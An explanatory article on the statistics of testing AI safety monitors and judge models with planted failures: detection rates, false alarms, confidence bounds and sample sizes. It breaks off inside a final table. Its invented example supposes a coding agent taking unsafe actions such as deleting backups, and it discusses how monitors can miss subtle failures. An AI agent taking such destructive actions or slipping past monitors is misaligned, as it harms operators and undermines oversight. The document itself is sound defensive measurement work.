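# How many planted failures an AI safety evaluation needs to demonstrate a high detection rate

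## What an evaluation with planted failures measures

AI developers use detectors to look for failures in the behaviour of AI systems. A detector may be a monitor (a model that reads transcripts of an AI agent's work and flags suspicious actions), a judge model that grades the agent's output, a human reviewer, or an auditing agent that questions a model to uncover hidden tendencies. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with hidden behaviours for such auditing agents to find. An evaluation with planted failures tests the detector, not the system it watches. Testers deliberately put failures into some of the test cases, give all the cases to the detector, and count how many of the failures it finds. How well that count supports a claim such as "this monitor finds at least 90% of unsafe actions" depends largely on how many failures the testers planted.

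In an invented example, a company runs a coding agent and has a monitor that flags unsafe actions in the agent's transcripts. To test the monitor, engineers collect 250 transcripts they have confirmed are harmless. They write an unsafe action, such as a command that deletes a backup, into each of 50 transcripts. These 50 are the planted failures, and the 200 unchanged transcripts are the clean cases. The monitor flags 46 of the planted failures, which are hits, and doesn't flag the other 4, which are misses. It also flags 6 of the clean cases, which are false alarms.

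The monitor found 46 of the 50 planted failures in this test, a score of 92%. Its detection rate is the probability that it finds a failure of this kind, over all the cases the engineers might have written, and the test can only estimate it. If the cases are independent, a monitor with a detection rate of 85% would still find at least 46 of 50 about one time in nine. The false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging a clean case, and 6 false alarms in 200 clean cases give an estimate of about 3%.

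The test includes clean cases because a detection rate on planted failures can be meaningless without a false-alarm rate to compare it with. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took 193 verified-correct runs of tasks on electronic health records and made 416 faulty copies, each with one clinical error, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Judge models that received only the task and the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs. When the errors left the answer unchanged, the judges flagged the faulty copies no more often than the correct originals. Counting only hits would have credited them with detecting errors that their input did not contain. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, found the same problem with a simulated support desk. A judge model flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on the type, although its input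 was the same as for a clean run.

### Why testers plant failures

In ordinary use, a company doesn't find out about the unsafe actions its monitor misses. Suppose the monitor flags 30 transcripts in a month and reviewers confirm that 20 of them contain an unsafe action. The company then knows of 20 hits and 10 false alarms, but not whether 20 transcripts that month contained an unsafe action or 200 did, so the detection rate could be 100% or 10%.

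Comparing the monitor with a second detector is of limited help. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, examines the monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic use to review the work of their own internal agents. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees catch only the obvious cases, because the employees and the monitor may both miss the subtle ones. Both companies also test their monitors on planted failures that they call synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that contain harmful actions by design.

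The remaining alternative is to have people read a large number of ordinary transcripts and find the natural failures by hand. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated how much reading this takes. They had built AI scanners that look for defects in benchmarks, such as a task that leaves the answer where the agent can read it. To estimate how many of the real defects a scanner catches, they wanted about 100 confirmed ones, which would put the lower bound near 78% for a scanner that truly finds 85%. If one transcript in ten contains a defect, that means reading about 1,000 transcripts. They sampled flagged transcripts more heavily to reduce the reading, but still had trouble reaching 100 defects. For one scanner that looked for broken tools, the resulting estimate was 74%, with an interval from 42%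 to 100%. Mohl and colleagues concede that the human graders may also have overlooked defects, in which case the count of real defects used to calculate the detection rate would be too low.

Planting failures avoids both difficulties because the testers choose how many failures there are and know where each one is. It can also reveal a type of failure that a detector always misses. Ghafouri deleted a required laboratory check from 38 correct runs, and the benchmark's own grader accepted all 38. Counting that grader's ordinary verdicts would not have revealed this. But planting requires the additional assumption that a detector's performance on planted failures carries over to real ones.

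The methods are much older than AI monitors. In acceptance testing, a buyer tests a sample of parts and takes the delivery only if few enough fail. Reliability testing applies similar reasoning to how long or how often a product works. In both, testers set in advance the chance that a bad product gets through. Aircraft engineers applied the idea to detectors by giving inspectors specimens with known cracks. They measure the probability of detection, which AFGROW, a technical site on crack growth, defines as the proportion of all cracks of a given size that the inspection will find. Under NASA guidance, testers check whether an inspection method, in the hands of a specific inspector, exceeds 90% detection with 95% confidence, and they also check false calls. In one common version, explained in ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*, an inspector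 passes by finding 29 flaws out of 29. The US Air Force, according to AFGROW, prefers to estimate a curve of detection rate against crack size. Software engineers planted bugs for a different purpose, to estimate how many real ones remained in a program. *Software Quality* traces the practice to Harlan Mills of IBM. In an exercise from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers plant 100 bugs and find 73 of them, along with 219 real ones. If real bugs are exactly as easy to find as planted ones, 219 is 73% of the real total, so the program had 300 real bugs and 81 are still in it.

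### Three questions that share a formula

If an event has a 5% chance of happening in each of 59 independent cases, the chance that it never happens is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or 4.9%. That small piece of arithmetic turns up in three different places in AI evaluation, and people mix them up easily because the numbers come out the same:

- **How good is the detector at finding a failure that is there?** Testers plant 59 failures and the detector finds every one. A detector with a detection rate of 95% or lower would manage this less than 5% of the time.
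- **How rarely does the system under test fail?** Evaluators run the system 59 times and see no failure. A system that fails in 5% of runs or more would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time.
- **How many items must an auditor pick at random to meet at least one bad one?** If 5% of the items are bad, 59 picks give a 95% chance of meeting one.

Only a test of the detector needs planted failures. In that test, n is the number of planted failures. In the other two cases, n is the number of runs or items, most of which presumably contain no failure.

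Much recent statistical work on AI safety evaluation concerns the failure rate of the system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful output are enough to keep the risk of wrongly certifying a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. The paper also shows that such evidence quickly weakens as harm gets rarer. A clean record on 520 prompts barely helps distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, since it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the question as a test of whether a model's success rate on a dangerous task lies below a threshold, and conclude that several widely cited evaluations were too small for the policy claims attached to them.

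All of these calculations assume that someone notices a harmful output when it occurs. If the system fails with probability p and the detector finds a failure with probability d, then each run yields a visible failure with probability p × d, and the chance of a clean record over n runs is (1 − pd)^n. Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a 5% defect rate takes 59 transcripts if the grader is perfect and 119 if it misses half of the defects. (They also give 99 transcripts for ruling out a rate of 2.5% with a perfect grader, which looks like a slip, because 99 fits a rate of 3% and 2.5% takes 119.) This calculation assumes a detection rate, and a clean record cannot be evidence for that rate, because a system that never fails and a detector that misses every failure produce the same record.

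Random audits are the easiest of the three to mistake for a test of the detector, because people describe their results with the word "detection". A good example is Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Their proposal has nothing to do with monitors. It responds to the fact that AI now writes most of the code at frontier laboratories: independent auditors would pick pieces of research work and question the responsible staff, without AI assistance, to see whether those people understand what they have built. A piece of work fails the audit if they do not. Bodkin and colleagues ask how many audits it takes to run into at least one such failure. If a share q of all the work would fail, and the auditors choose n pieces at random, the chance of meeting at least one failure is

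1 − (1 − q)^n

since (1 − q)^n is the chance that every chosen piece passes. This gives the following numbers of audits.

| Share of work that would fail (q) | Audits for a 50% chance of meeting a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues label these columns "50% detection", "90% detection" and "99% detection". The labels are reasonable for their purpose of noticing a systematic loss of understanding somewhere in an organisation, because a single failed audit is enough to trigger closer scrutiny. But the 45 in the table is the number of audits needed for a 90% chance of at least one failed audit, not the number of test cases needed to show that a monitor has a 90% detection rate.

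The percentages in the table describe the whole audit programme and assume an auditor who recognises every failure that comes up. If the auditor recognises only half of them, 90 audits at a 5% failure rate give about a 90% chance of at least one recognised failure, instead of the 99% in the table. Running 182 audits brings the chance back to 99% with the same auditor. An audit programme can reasonably make up for a weak auditor by running more audits, but its overall percentage is then useless as evidence of how well the auditor recognises failures.

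Random audits also contain very few of the failures that would provide such evidence. Ninety audits at a 5% failure rate include four or five failures on average. Even if someone could establish afterwards that there were exactly five and that the auditor caught them all, an auditor with a 55% detection rate would do as well about one time in twenty. So a perfect record on five failures demonstrates only that the detection rate is at least about 55%, at 95% confidence. The 85 or so sound pieces of work provide evidence only about false alarms.

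### What 95% confidence means

The target rate is the detection rate that a detector must be shown to exceed. In a pass-or-fail test, confidence is one minus the largest chance that a detector at or below the target rate passes. Suppose the invented monitor has a target rate of 95% and passes only if it finds all 59 planted failures. A monitor with a detection rate of exactly 95% passes this test 4.9% of the time. One with a detection rate of 90% passes 0.2% of the time, and worse monitors pass even less often. The largest of these chances is 4.9%, so the test has just over 95% confidence.

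This statement is about the test, and it was true before anyone ran it. It does not mean that a monitor that passed is 95% likely to be good. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls the same inference from confidence intervals the fundamental confidence fallacy, and attributes it to confusing what is known before seeing the data with what is known afterwards. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that the 95% refers to how often the procedure is right over very many studies, if all its assumptions hold. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found this misreading in every population that researchers had studied, including experienced and well-educated people.

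The two readings can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A company gives the 59-failure test to 200 candidate monitors. Of these, 180 have a detection rate of exactly 95%, which does not exceed the target, and 20 have a detection rate of 99%. About 9 of the 180 weaker monitors pass by luck. About 11 of the 20 better ones pass, since even a 99% detector often misses at least one failure in 59. Nearly half of the roughly 20 monitors that pass therefore do not meet the claim, even though the test worked as intended and rejected about 171 of the 180 weaker ones.

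If a second company has the reverse mix, with 20 weaker monitors and 180 better ones, about 1 weaker monitor and roughly 100 better ones pass, so a monitor that has passed is about 99% likely to be one of the better ones. Both companies use the same test, and the passing monitors have the same score of 59 out of 59. The likelihood differs because the companies tested different mixes of monitors, which can't be inferred from the test result.

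Estimating the probability that this particular monitor is good requires information from outside the test, such as the record of similar monitors. Statisticians express this information formally as a prior distribution. Combining the prior with the test result gives a Bayesian probability, which is a different quantity from confidence. Without a prior, an accurate report of a pass would say that the monitor passed a test that a monitor at or below the target rate passes at most 5% of the time.

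## Stating the claim and counting false alarms

Engineers who test a detector have to settle their claim before they build any test cases, because many of the choices involved can turn a fail into a pass if made afterwards. In the invented example, the company wants to claim, at 95% confidence, that its monitor flags more than 90% of transcripts where the coding agent takes an unsafe action. The full claim has seven parts.

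| Part of the claim | The company's choice (invented) |
|---|---|
| Detector | One monitor model with a fixed version, prompt, input and flagging threshold |
| Population of failures | Transcripts of the coding agent that contain an action from a written list, such as deleting a backup |
| Hit | The monitor flags the transcript |
| Unit | One transcript |
| Target rate | 90% |
| Confidence | 95% |
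| Largest acceptable false-alarm rate | 2% of clean transcripts, also at 95% confidence |

The detector needs an exact description because small changes to it can alter its results. NASA guidance fixes the method, the inspector and the signal threshold. Mohammadi kept the judge model and prompt the same but updated the software that runs the model. The number of clean runs the judge flagged fell from 33 to 23 out of 100, and its flag rate on some types of fault changed by as much as 54 percentage points.

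The population matters because a detection rate is an average over the failures in it. Suppose the monitor finds 98% of blatant unsafe actions and 60% of disguised ones. If nine failures in ten are blatant, its detection rate is 94%, and if half of them are, it is 79%. Bismut and Straub (2021), in *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support*, derive the same dependence for non-destructive evaluation (inspecting a part without damaging it), where the overall rate is the detection rate at each defect size, averaged over the sizes that occur. They complain that recent studies have largely ignored this dependence.

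### What counts as a hit

In crack inspection, ASTM (2023) defines a hit as an existing flaw that the inspector reports. A transcript is much larger than a bolt hole, so a monitor can flag it for the wrong reason. If the monitor flags a transcript because of a harmless command near the top and misses the deleted backup further down, it still scores a hit under the company's definition.

A stricter definition of a hit can lower the score a great deal. One of Mohammadi's judges, a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to check every step, flagged 257 of 300 faulty runs, or 86%, but named the wrong type of fault in 74 of them. Its score falls to 61% if a hit requires the right type, and to 72% if a hit requires the exact step where the fault occurred. The 86% is the relevant figure for a company whose reviewers read every flagged transcript in full, while the 61% is relevant if the company sends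 different faults to different specialists.

Strict definitions also have problems. One of Mohammadi's fault types was an agent that stopped too early. The answer key listed the last completed step as the location, so a judge that named the missing next step scored a miss. Evaluations that ask for the location also still need to count false alarms. A smaller judge with 8 billion parameters flagged every clean run, yet it named the right step for 74% of the faults, slightly more than the better judge did.

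If the detector may guess more than once, the claim has to include the number of guesses. AuditBench, for instance, allows ten. If there are 20 possible failures, ten random guesses will include the correct one half the time.

The unit affects false alarms as well as hits. A monitor that wrongly flags one action in a thousand will flag almost 10% of clean transcripts if each transcript contains 100 actions and the errors are independent.

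### Where the target rate comes from

The target should follow from how many undetected failures the company can accept:

failures that get through = failures that occur × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose the coding agent produces 10,000 transcripts a month and takes an unsafe action in 1% of them, or 100. If the company can accept 10 undetected failures a month, the monitor may miss 10% of failures, so the target detection rate is 90%. If the company can accept only 2, the target is 98%. The target is also 98% if the company can accept 10 but the agent fails in 5% of transcripts, because 10 is 2% of the resulting 500 failures.

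The company can't observe how many failures occur, so it has to assume a number, preferably a pessimistic one. The result is also only an average. With 100 failures a month and an independent 10% chance of missing each, 15 or more get through in about one month out of fourteen.

Aircraft engineers mostly follow a convention instead. They look for 90% detection at 95% confidence, written as 90/95, which is the standard behind the 29-out-of-29 test. Bismut and Straub say the basis for these two numbers is arbitrary. They cite a 1979 account that attributes them to a wish for conservatism and to the practicalities of testing programmes, but add that 90/95 still counts as best practice.

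Berens and Hovey (1984), in *Flaw Detection Reliability Criteria*, a report for the US Air Force, object that nobody can use the 90/95 figure in a risk assessment, because it has no link to the number of flaws that an inspection leaves behind. They propose calculating that quantity directly. If f(x) describes how common cracks of length x are before the inspection, and POD(x) is the probability of detecting one, then the probability that a crack longer than a remains afterwards is

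H(a) = ∫ [1 − POD(x)] f(x) dx, taken over all lengths above a

When only a share p of the inspected sites can contain such a crack, they multiply the result by p. The company's formula is the same calculation with a single detection rate for all failures. It illustrates the objection. If one company's agent causes 100 failures a month and another's causes 5,000, monitors with a detection rate of exactly 90% miss an average of 10 a month at the first company and 500 at the second. Passing a 90/95 test doesn't show which situation a company is in. It also doesn't show how far above 90% the detection rate is, so a pass can support an upper limit on the average number of missed failures but not a forecast.

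Another reason for caution in borrowing the number is that the Air Force may get a second chance to find a crack, because it schedules an inspection at half the predicted time for a crack to reach a critical size. Catching an agent after it has deleted a backup is too late to prevent the loss, so a company that relies on the monitor alone may need a target well above 90%.

### False alarms and paired discrimination

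A monitor that flags every transcript has a detection rate of 100%. Mohammadi's 8-billion-parameter judge came close, flagging 397 of 400 runs. Its detection rate was 99%, and its F1 score (a common summary of accuracy) was a respectable 0.85 because three quarters of the runs were faulty. Ghafouri's answer-only judges had a milder form of the same problem, with a false-alarm rate of 56%.

When testers make each faulty case by editing a clean one, they can run the detector on both versions and subtract:

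paired discrimination = flag rate on the faulty copies − flag rate on their clean originals

Suppose the company has kept the originals of its 50 altered transcripts. The monitor flags 46 of the altered transcripts and 2 of the originals, so its paired discrimination is 92% − 4%, or 88 percentage points. Counting pairs gives the same result. If the monitor flags only the altered transcript in 45 pairs and only the original in 1, its paired discrimination is (45 − 1)/50.

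Subtracting false alarms can remove most of an apparently good score. In Mohammadi's study, a judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of those that did not. Its paired discrimination was 39 points on the first group and 5 on the second.

A report should give the two rates behind paired discrimination as well as the difference between them. A monitor that flags 95% of failures and 15% of clean cases has the same difference as one that flags 82% and 2%, but it produces over seven times as many false alarms. The method also assumes that the detector reacts to the failure and not to other traces of the editing. Ghafouri checked this with 60 copies that contained only harmless edits, such as reordered fields, and found little change in the judges' verdicts.

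### How many clean cases the test needs

The arithmetic that gave 59 cases for a 5% rate also works for false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 2%, the company needs 149 independent clean transcripts with no flags, since 0.98^149 is just under 5%. It can also allow a few false alarms if it uses more transcripts.

| False-alarm limit | Clean cases if none may be flagged | If one may be | If two may be |
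|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The monitor raised 6 false alarms on 200 clean transcripts in the company's first test. The upper 95% bound on its false-alarm rate is about 5.8%, so it has not met the 2% limit. Even a perfect record on a small set is weak evidence, because a judge that flagged none of Mohammadi's 100 clean runs could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval.

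The smallest tests are also hard to pass. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 1%, half the 2% limit, has only a 22% chance of flagging none of 149 clean transcripts. If the test uses 1,000 clean transcripts and allows up to 12 false alarms, the same monitor passes about 79% of the time, and a pass still gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below the limit.

The company can collect this evidence in ordinary use, because reviewers read the flagged transcripts anyway and nearly all the traffic is clean when failures are rare. Ordinary traffic also has the right mix of clean cases, and a different mix can give a very different false-alarm rate. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, the judge that saw only the request and reply flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full-price refund and none of the 50 clean runs in three other categories.

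The limit on false alarms should depend on how much money or work each one wastes. Bismut and Straub describe how early aircraft work left false calls out of its models, on the assumption that an unnecessary repair could only make the aircraft safer. They note that unnecessary repairs to bridges and other large structures can cost a lot. Koshti (2019), a NASA engineer, wants the false-call rate limited to protect budgets and schedules, and NASA guidance recommends a limit of 1% at 95% confidence alongside its 90/95 requirement. The invented company has enough reviewers to handle about 200 false alarms a month, which is 2% of its roughly 10,000 transcripts.

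### How many flags are correct

The share of flags that are correct depends on prevalence, meaning the share of transcripts that contain a failure. With prevalence q, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share is

qd / (qd + (1 − q)f)

For 10,000 transcripts and a monitor that finds exactly 90% of failures, this gives the following numbers.

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags at 1% prevalence | Correct flags at 5% prevalence |
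|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 189 (48%) | 450 of 545 (83%) |
| 2% | 90 of 288 (31%) | 450 of 640 (70%) |
| 5.8% | 90 of 664 (14%) | 450 of 1,001 (45%) |

So at 1% prevalence, about two out of three flags would be wrong for a monitor that only just meets both halves of the company's claim. Ghafouri calculates similar figures for the strongest of six clinical judges, whose warnings would be correct 25% of the time at 1% prevalence and 63% at 5%. Statistical Engineering's *False Positives* gives an example with a prevalence of 0.3%, where a test finds 90% of cases but 97% of its positive results are false. Repeating the test doesn't fix this, because the second result is not independent of the first.

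Such a monitor can still be useful. At 1% prevalence and a 2% false-alarm rate, the 9,712 transcripts it leaves unflagged contain only 10 failures, or about one in a thousand, compared with one in a hundred across all transcripts. The test set can't provide these shares because failures are much more common in it than in ordinary traffic. In the company's first test, a fifth of the transcripts were faulty and 46 of the 52 flags (88%) were correct. In ordinary traffic, the share of correct flags would be far lower.

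### Comparing detectors

Many detectors calculate a score for each case and flag the case if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms, until the detector flags everything. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds. Two detection rates are comparable only if they were measured at the same false-alarm rate.

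Ghafouri's results show how misleading a raw detection rate can be. The judge gpt-oss 120B flagged 96% of the faults and 14% of the correct runs, while Gemma 3 27B flagged 85% of the faults and 3% of the correct runs. On the area under the ROC curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, gpt-oss 120B scored 0.93 and Gemma 0.94.

To compare two monitors fairly, the company can set their thresholds so that both flag 2% of a separate collection of clean transcripts, then test both on the same planted failures. This requires recorded scores, not just verdicts. According to AFGROW, crack inspectors do something similar. They record signals down to a very low threshold during the demonstration and later set the working threshold at an acceptable rate of extra indications. The planted failures must be the same for both monitors because an ROC curve is valid only for the population of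 failures that produced it. Bismut and Straub calculate the ROC curve for one inspection system with three different sets of defects and get three clearly different curves.

Testers can also give a yes-or-no detector a threshold by running it several times and choosing how many runs must raise an alarm. Mohammadi ran a judge three times on each case and compared flagging a case when most runs raised an alarm with flagging it when any run did. On one type of fault, an invented promise to the customer, the second rule increased the detection rate from 16% to 36%. It also increased the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%, and at 5% prevalence the share of correct flags would fall from 82% to 70%.

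### When a judge model decides what counts as a hit

A simple script can check whether the monitor flagged a transcript. Scoring is harder if the monitor also has to explain in its own words what went wrong, since someone has to decide whether "removed old files" describes the planted deletion of a backup. Testers can have a judge model decide, but its errors then affect the measured detection rate.

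Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers against lists of required elements. The model accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Suppose a judge with these error rates scores a monitor that correctly identifies 90% of planted failures. The recorded rate is 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.104, or about 91%. This small increase raises the chance of a recorded 29 out of 29 from 4.7% to 6.4%, so the test no longer gives 95% confidence. The errors may also be concentrated, as in Zhu's data, where 25 of the 85 errors fell on five of the 130 checklist lines.

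Testers can learn these error rates only from cases with known answers. Zhu shows that a standard measure of internal consistency can't replace such cases, because it was nearly the same for the judge's verdicts (0.522) as for error-free verdicts (0.523).

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build the judge's error rates into the test. Their aim is to show that a language model's failure rate is below a limit α, using a large set of cases that a judge has scored and a small set that people have labelled. The same method works for a detector if its miss rate takes the place of the failure rate. Let t be the share of true misses that the judge records as misses, and r the share of true hits that it wrongly records as misses. A detector exactly at the limit then has a recorded miss rate of

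α′ = r + (t − r)α

The detector passes at 95% confidence if its recorded miss rate is below

α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/N + α²t(1 − t)/m + (1 − α)²r(1 − r)/h ]

where N is the number of cases that only the judge scored, and m and h are the numbers of true misses and true hits in the hand-labelled set. The first term under the root is the ordinary uncertainty of a sample. The other two are there because t and r are themselves estimates.

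Suppose that in a larger test, a judge scores 1,000 planted failures, and people label another 200, finding that the monitor missed 10 and caught 190. The judge correctly records 8 of the 10 misses but wrongly records 2 of the 190 hits as misses. With a 10% limit on the miss rate, the monitor passes if the judge records at most 61 misses in the 1,000 cases. If the company knew the judge's error rates exactly, it could allow 74. If it assumed the judge made no errors, it would allow 84 by the same type of calculation, and a monitor with a detection rate of exactly 90% would pass more than a quarter of the time.

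Having to estimate the judge's error rates reduces the test's power. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "Oracle Gap", and labelling more cases by hand narrows it. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the rate of wrongful passes stayed near the intended 5%. Their guarantee is only approximate, though, because it relies on normal approximations. They warn that these may be poor for very small labelled sets or rare failures, so ten misses may be too few. They also require testers to choose the judge on separate data, because picking the judge that does best on the labelled set makes wrongful passes more likely.

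Adding a judge can even make a test weaker than using the hand labels alone. For large samples, with R as the true miss rate, Feng and colleagues prove that the judge helps only if

(t − r)² > [ α²t(1 − t)/R + (1 − α)²r(1 − r)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ]

For the judge in the example and a monitor that really misses 5% of failures, the left side is 0.62 and the right side is 0.86. By this criterion, the company would be more likely to demonstrate its claim with the 200 hand-labelled cases than with the 1,000 that the judge scored.

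## How many planted failures a pass-or-fail test needs

To demonstrate a detection rate above 90% with 95% confidence, testers need at least 29 planted failures, and the detector has to find every one. If the test allows one miss, they need at least 46. These are the smallest numbers that give a detector with a true rate of 90% or lower less than a 5% chance of passing by luck.

### Plans that allow no misses

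Suppose the invented company's monitor falls just short of the claim, with a detection rate of exactly 90%. If the cases are independent, it finds all n planted failures with probability 0.9^n. That is 35% for 10 cases, 12% for 20, 5.2% for 28 and 4.7% for 29. The company wants this chance to be at most 5%, so it needs 29 cases. A monitor with a lower detection rate p is even less likely to pass, because p^n falls as p falls.

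For a general target rate p and confidence C, the requirement is

p^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(p)

For a 90% detection rate at 95% confidence, the formula gives −2.996 / −0.1054, or 28.4, which rounds up to 29 planted failures. Reliability engineers call this formula the success-run theorem. It gives the following sizes for zero-miss plans, which a detector passes only if it finds every planted failure.

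| Target rate | Cases at 90% confidence | At 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about half as many cases again, while raising the target detection rate from 90% to 99% takes ten times as many. At 95% confidence, the number of cases is roughly 3 divided by the allowed miss rate, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(p) is close to −(1 − p) when p is near 1. Halving the allowed miss rate therefore doubles the number of cases, so a 98% target takes 149 planted failures, about half as many as a 99% target.

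Generazio's *Directed Design of Experiments for Validating Probability of Detection Capability* lists four conditions for this kind of calculation: the testers fix the number of cases in advance, the results are independent, each result is a hit or a miss, and the chance of a hit is the same every time. Two cracks of equal length can differ in how easy they are to find, so AFGROW's *POD Analysis* meets the last condition by defining the detection rate as the chance of finding a crack drawn at random from all cracks of that size. The company can do the same if it draws its planted failures at random from the population its claim covers. If it writes 29 variations on one deleted backup, the cases are not independent and provide less information than 29 independent cases would.

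### Plans that allow some misses

A zero-miss plan rejects a detector for a single miss, however good it is otherwise. Testers can allow up to c misses if they plant more failures. A detector with a detection rate of exactly p then passes with probability

Σ C(n, k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(n − k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n cases the detector misses. The smallest n that brings this sum to 5% or less gives the plan.

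The entry for one allowed miss at a 90% target is easy to check by hand. With 46 cases, the chance of no misses is 0.9^46, or 0.79%. The chance of exactly one miss is 46 × 0.1 × 0.9^45, or 4.01%. The total is 4.8%, so 46 cases are enough. With 45 cases, the same sum comes to 5.2%, which is too high.

| Misses allowed | Cases for a 90% target | For a 95% target | For a 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
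| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

All of these use 95% confidence. AFGROW's list for a 90% target continues to 98 hits out of 103. Its entry for three misses, 72 hits out of 75, is one case too few. A detector with a 90% detection rate would pass that test 5.04% of the time, slightly more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

The required score is well above the target in every row. For a 90% target, the detector must score 100% on 29 planted failures, 98% on 46, or 96% on 76. In its first test, the company planted 50 failures, which allowed at most one miss, and the monitor missed four. Its score of 92% was above the target, but a monitor with a detection rate of exactly 90% would do at least as well 43% of the time. Demonstrating a detection rate above 90% with a score of 92% would take more than 600 planted failures.

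The company has to choose a row before the test. A larger plan that allows more misses gives a good detector a better chance of passing, which can justify the extra cases.

### The bound to report after the test

A pass shows only that the detection rate exceeds the target. Testers can also report a lower confidence bound, which is the highest target that the same result would have demonstrated. After n hits and no misses, the bound is

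(1 − C)^(1/n)

If an evaluation detects all 29 of 29 planted failures, the lower bound on its detection rate at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/29), or 90.2%. For 28 out of 28, the bound is 89.9%, so 28 cases are not enough to demonstrate a 90% detection rate.

If the detector missed some cases, testers can use the Clopper-Pearson bound. They replace c in the binomial sum with the observed number of misses and solve for the p that makes the sum equal 1 − C. For 95% confidence, the spreadsheet formula is BETA.INV(0.05, hits, misses + 1). The company's 50 planted failures could have given the following bounds.

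| Misses in 50 cases | Score | Lower 95% bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 98% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 96% | 87.9% |
| 3 | 94% | 85.2% |
| 4 | 92% | 82.6% |

The company can claim, at 95% confidence, that its monitor finds more than about 82% of such failures. The 92% score does not support a claim of 90%, which would require a new and larger test.

When a test has no misses, the rule of three puts the upper 95% bound on the miss rate at about 3/n, where n is the number of planted failures. For 50 hits out of 50, the rule gives 6%, and the exact figure is 5.8%. Because the rule slightly overestimates the bound, testers should use the exact formula for a borderline result like 29 out of 29, where the rule gives 10.3% instead of 9.8%.

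Another mistake is to use the two-sided 95% interval that many statistical packages return by default, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. A demonstration test concerns only the lower limit, so the whole 5% should go on that side. With the two-sided interval, the lower limit for 29 out of 29 is 88.1%, and it doesn't exceed 90% until 36 out of 36.

### Why common error bars fail after a perfect score

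Most published error bars for AI evaluations rely on the normal approximation, which puts the interval at

score ± 1.96 × √[ score × (1 − score) / n ]

If the detector finds every planted failure, the score is 1, the term under the root is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, whether there are 3 cases or 29. This happens because the approximation estimates the spread of the results from the sample, and a sample without misses has no spread. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows such collapsed intervals on a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions.

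The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same problem. It draws thousands of new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies among them. If all 29 observed results are hits, every new sample is also 29 hits. A detector with a 90% detection rate has a 21% chance of a perfect score on 15 cases, and after a perfect score the bootstrap estimate of its detection rate would be exactly 100%.

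Both methods remain unreliable when the monitor misses a few cases. With 28 hits out of 29, the normal approximation gives a one-sided lower bound of 91.0%, so a company that relied on it would pass the monitor. But a monitor with a detection rate of exactly 90% finds at least 28 out of 29 about 20% of the time, four times the risk the company meant to accept. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 cases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found bootstrap intervals overconfident almost everywhere in its simulations and strongly advises against using them with fewer than 100 cases.

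Both papers recommend the Wilson interval for a single proportion, and Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. They criticise the Clopper-Pearson interval as too wide. This advice is sensible for estimating how well a model does on a benchmark, but riskier for a demonstration test, because a method can be right 95% of the time on average over all possible detection rates and still be wrong too often at the target rate. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rate uniformly from 0 to 1 in their simulations, while a demonstration test has to control the error at the target. For a 90% target, the one-sided versions compare as follows.

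| Method for the lower 95% bound | Smallest perfect score with a bound above 90% | Chance that a 90% detector achieves it |
|---|---|---|
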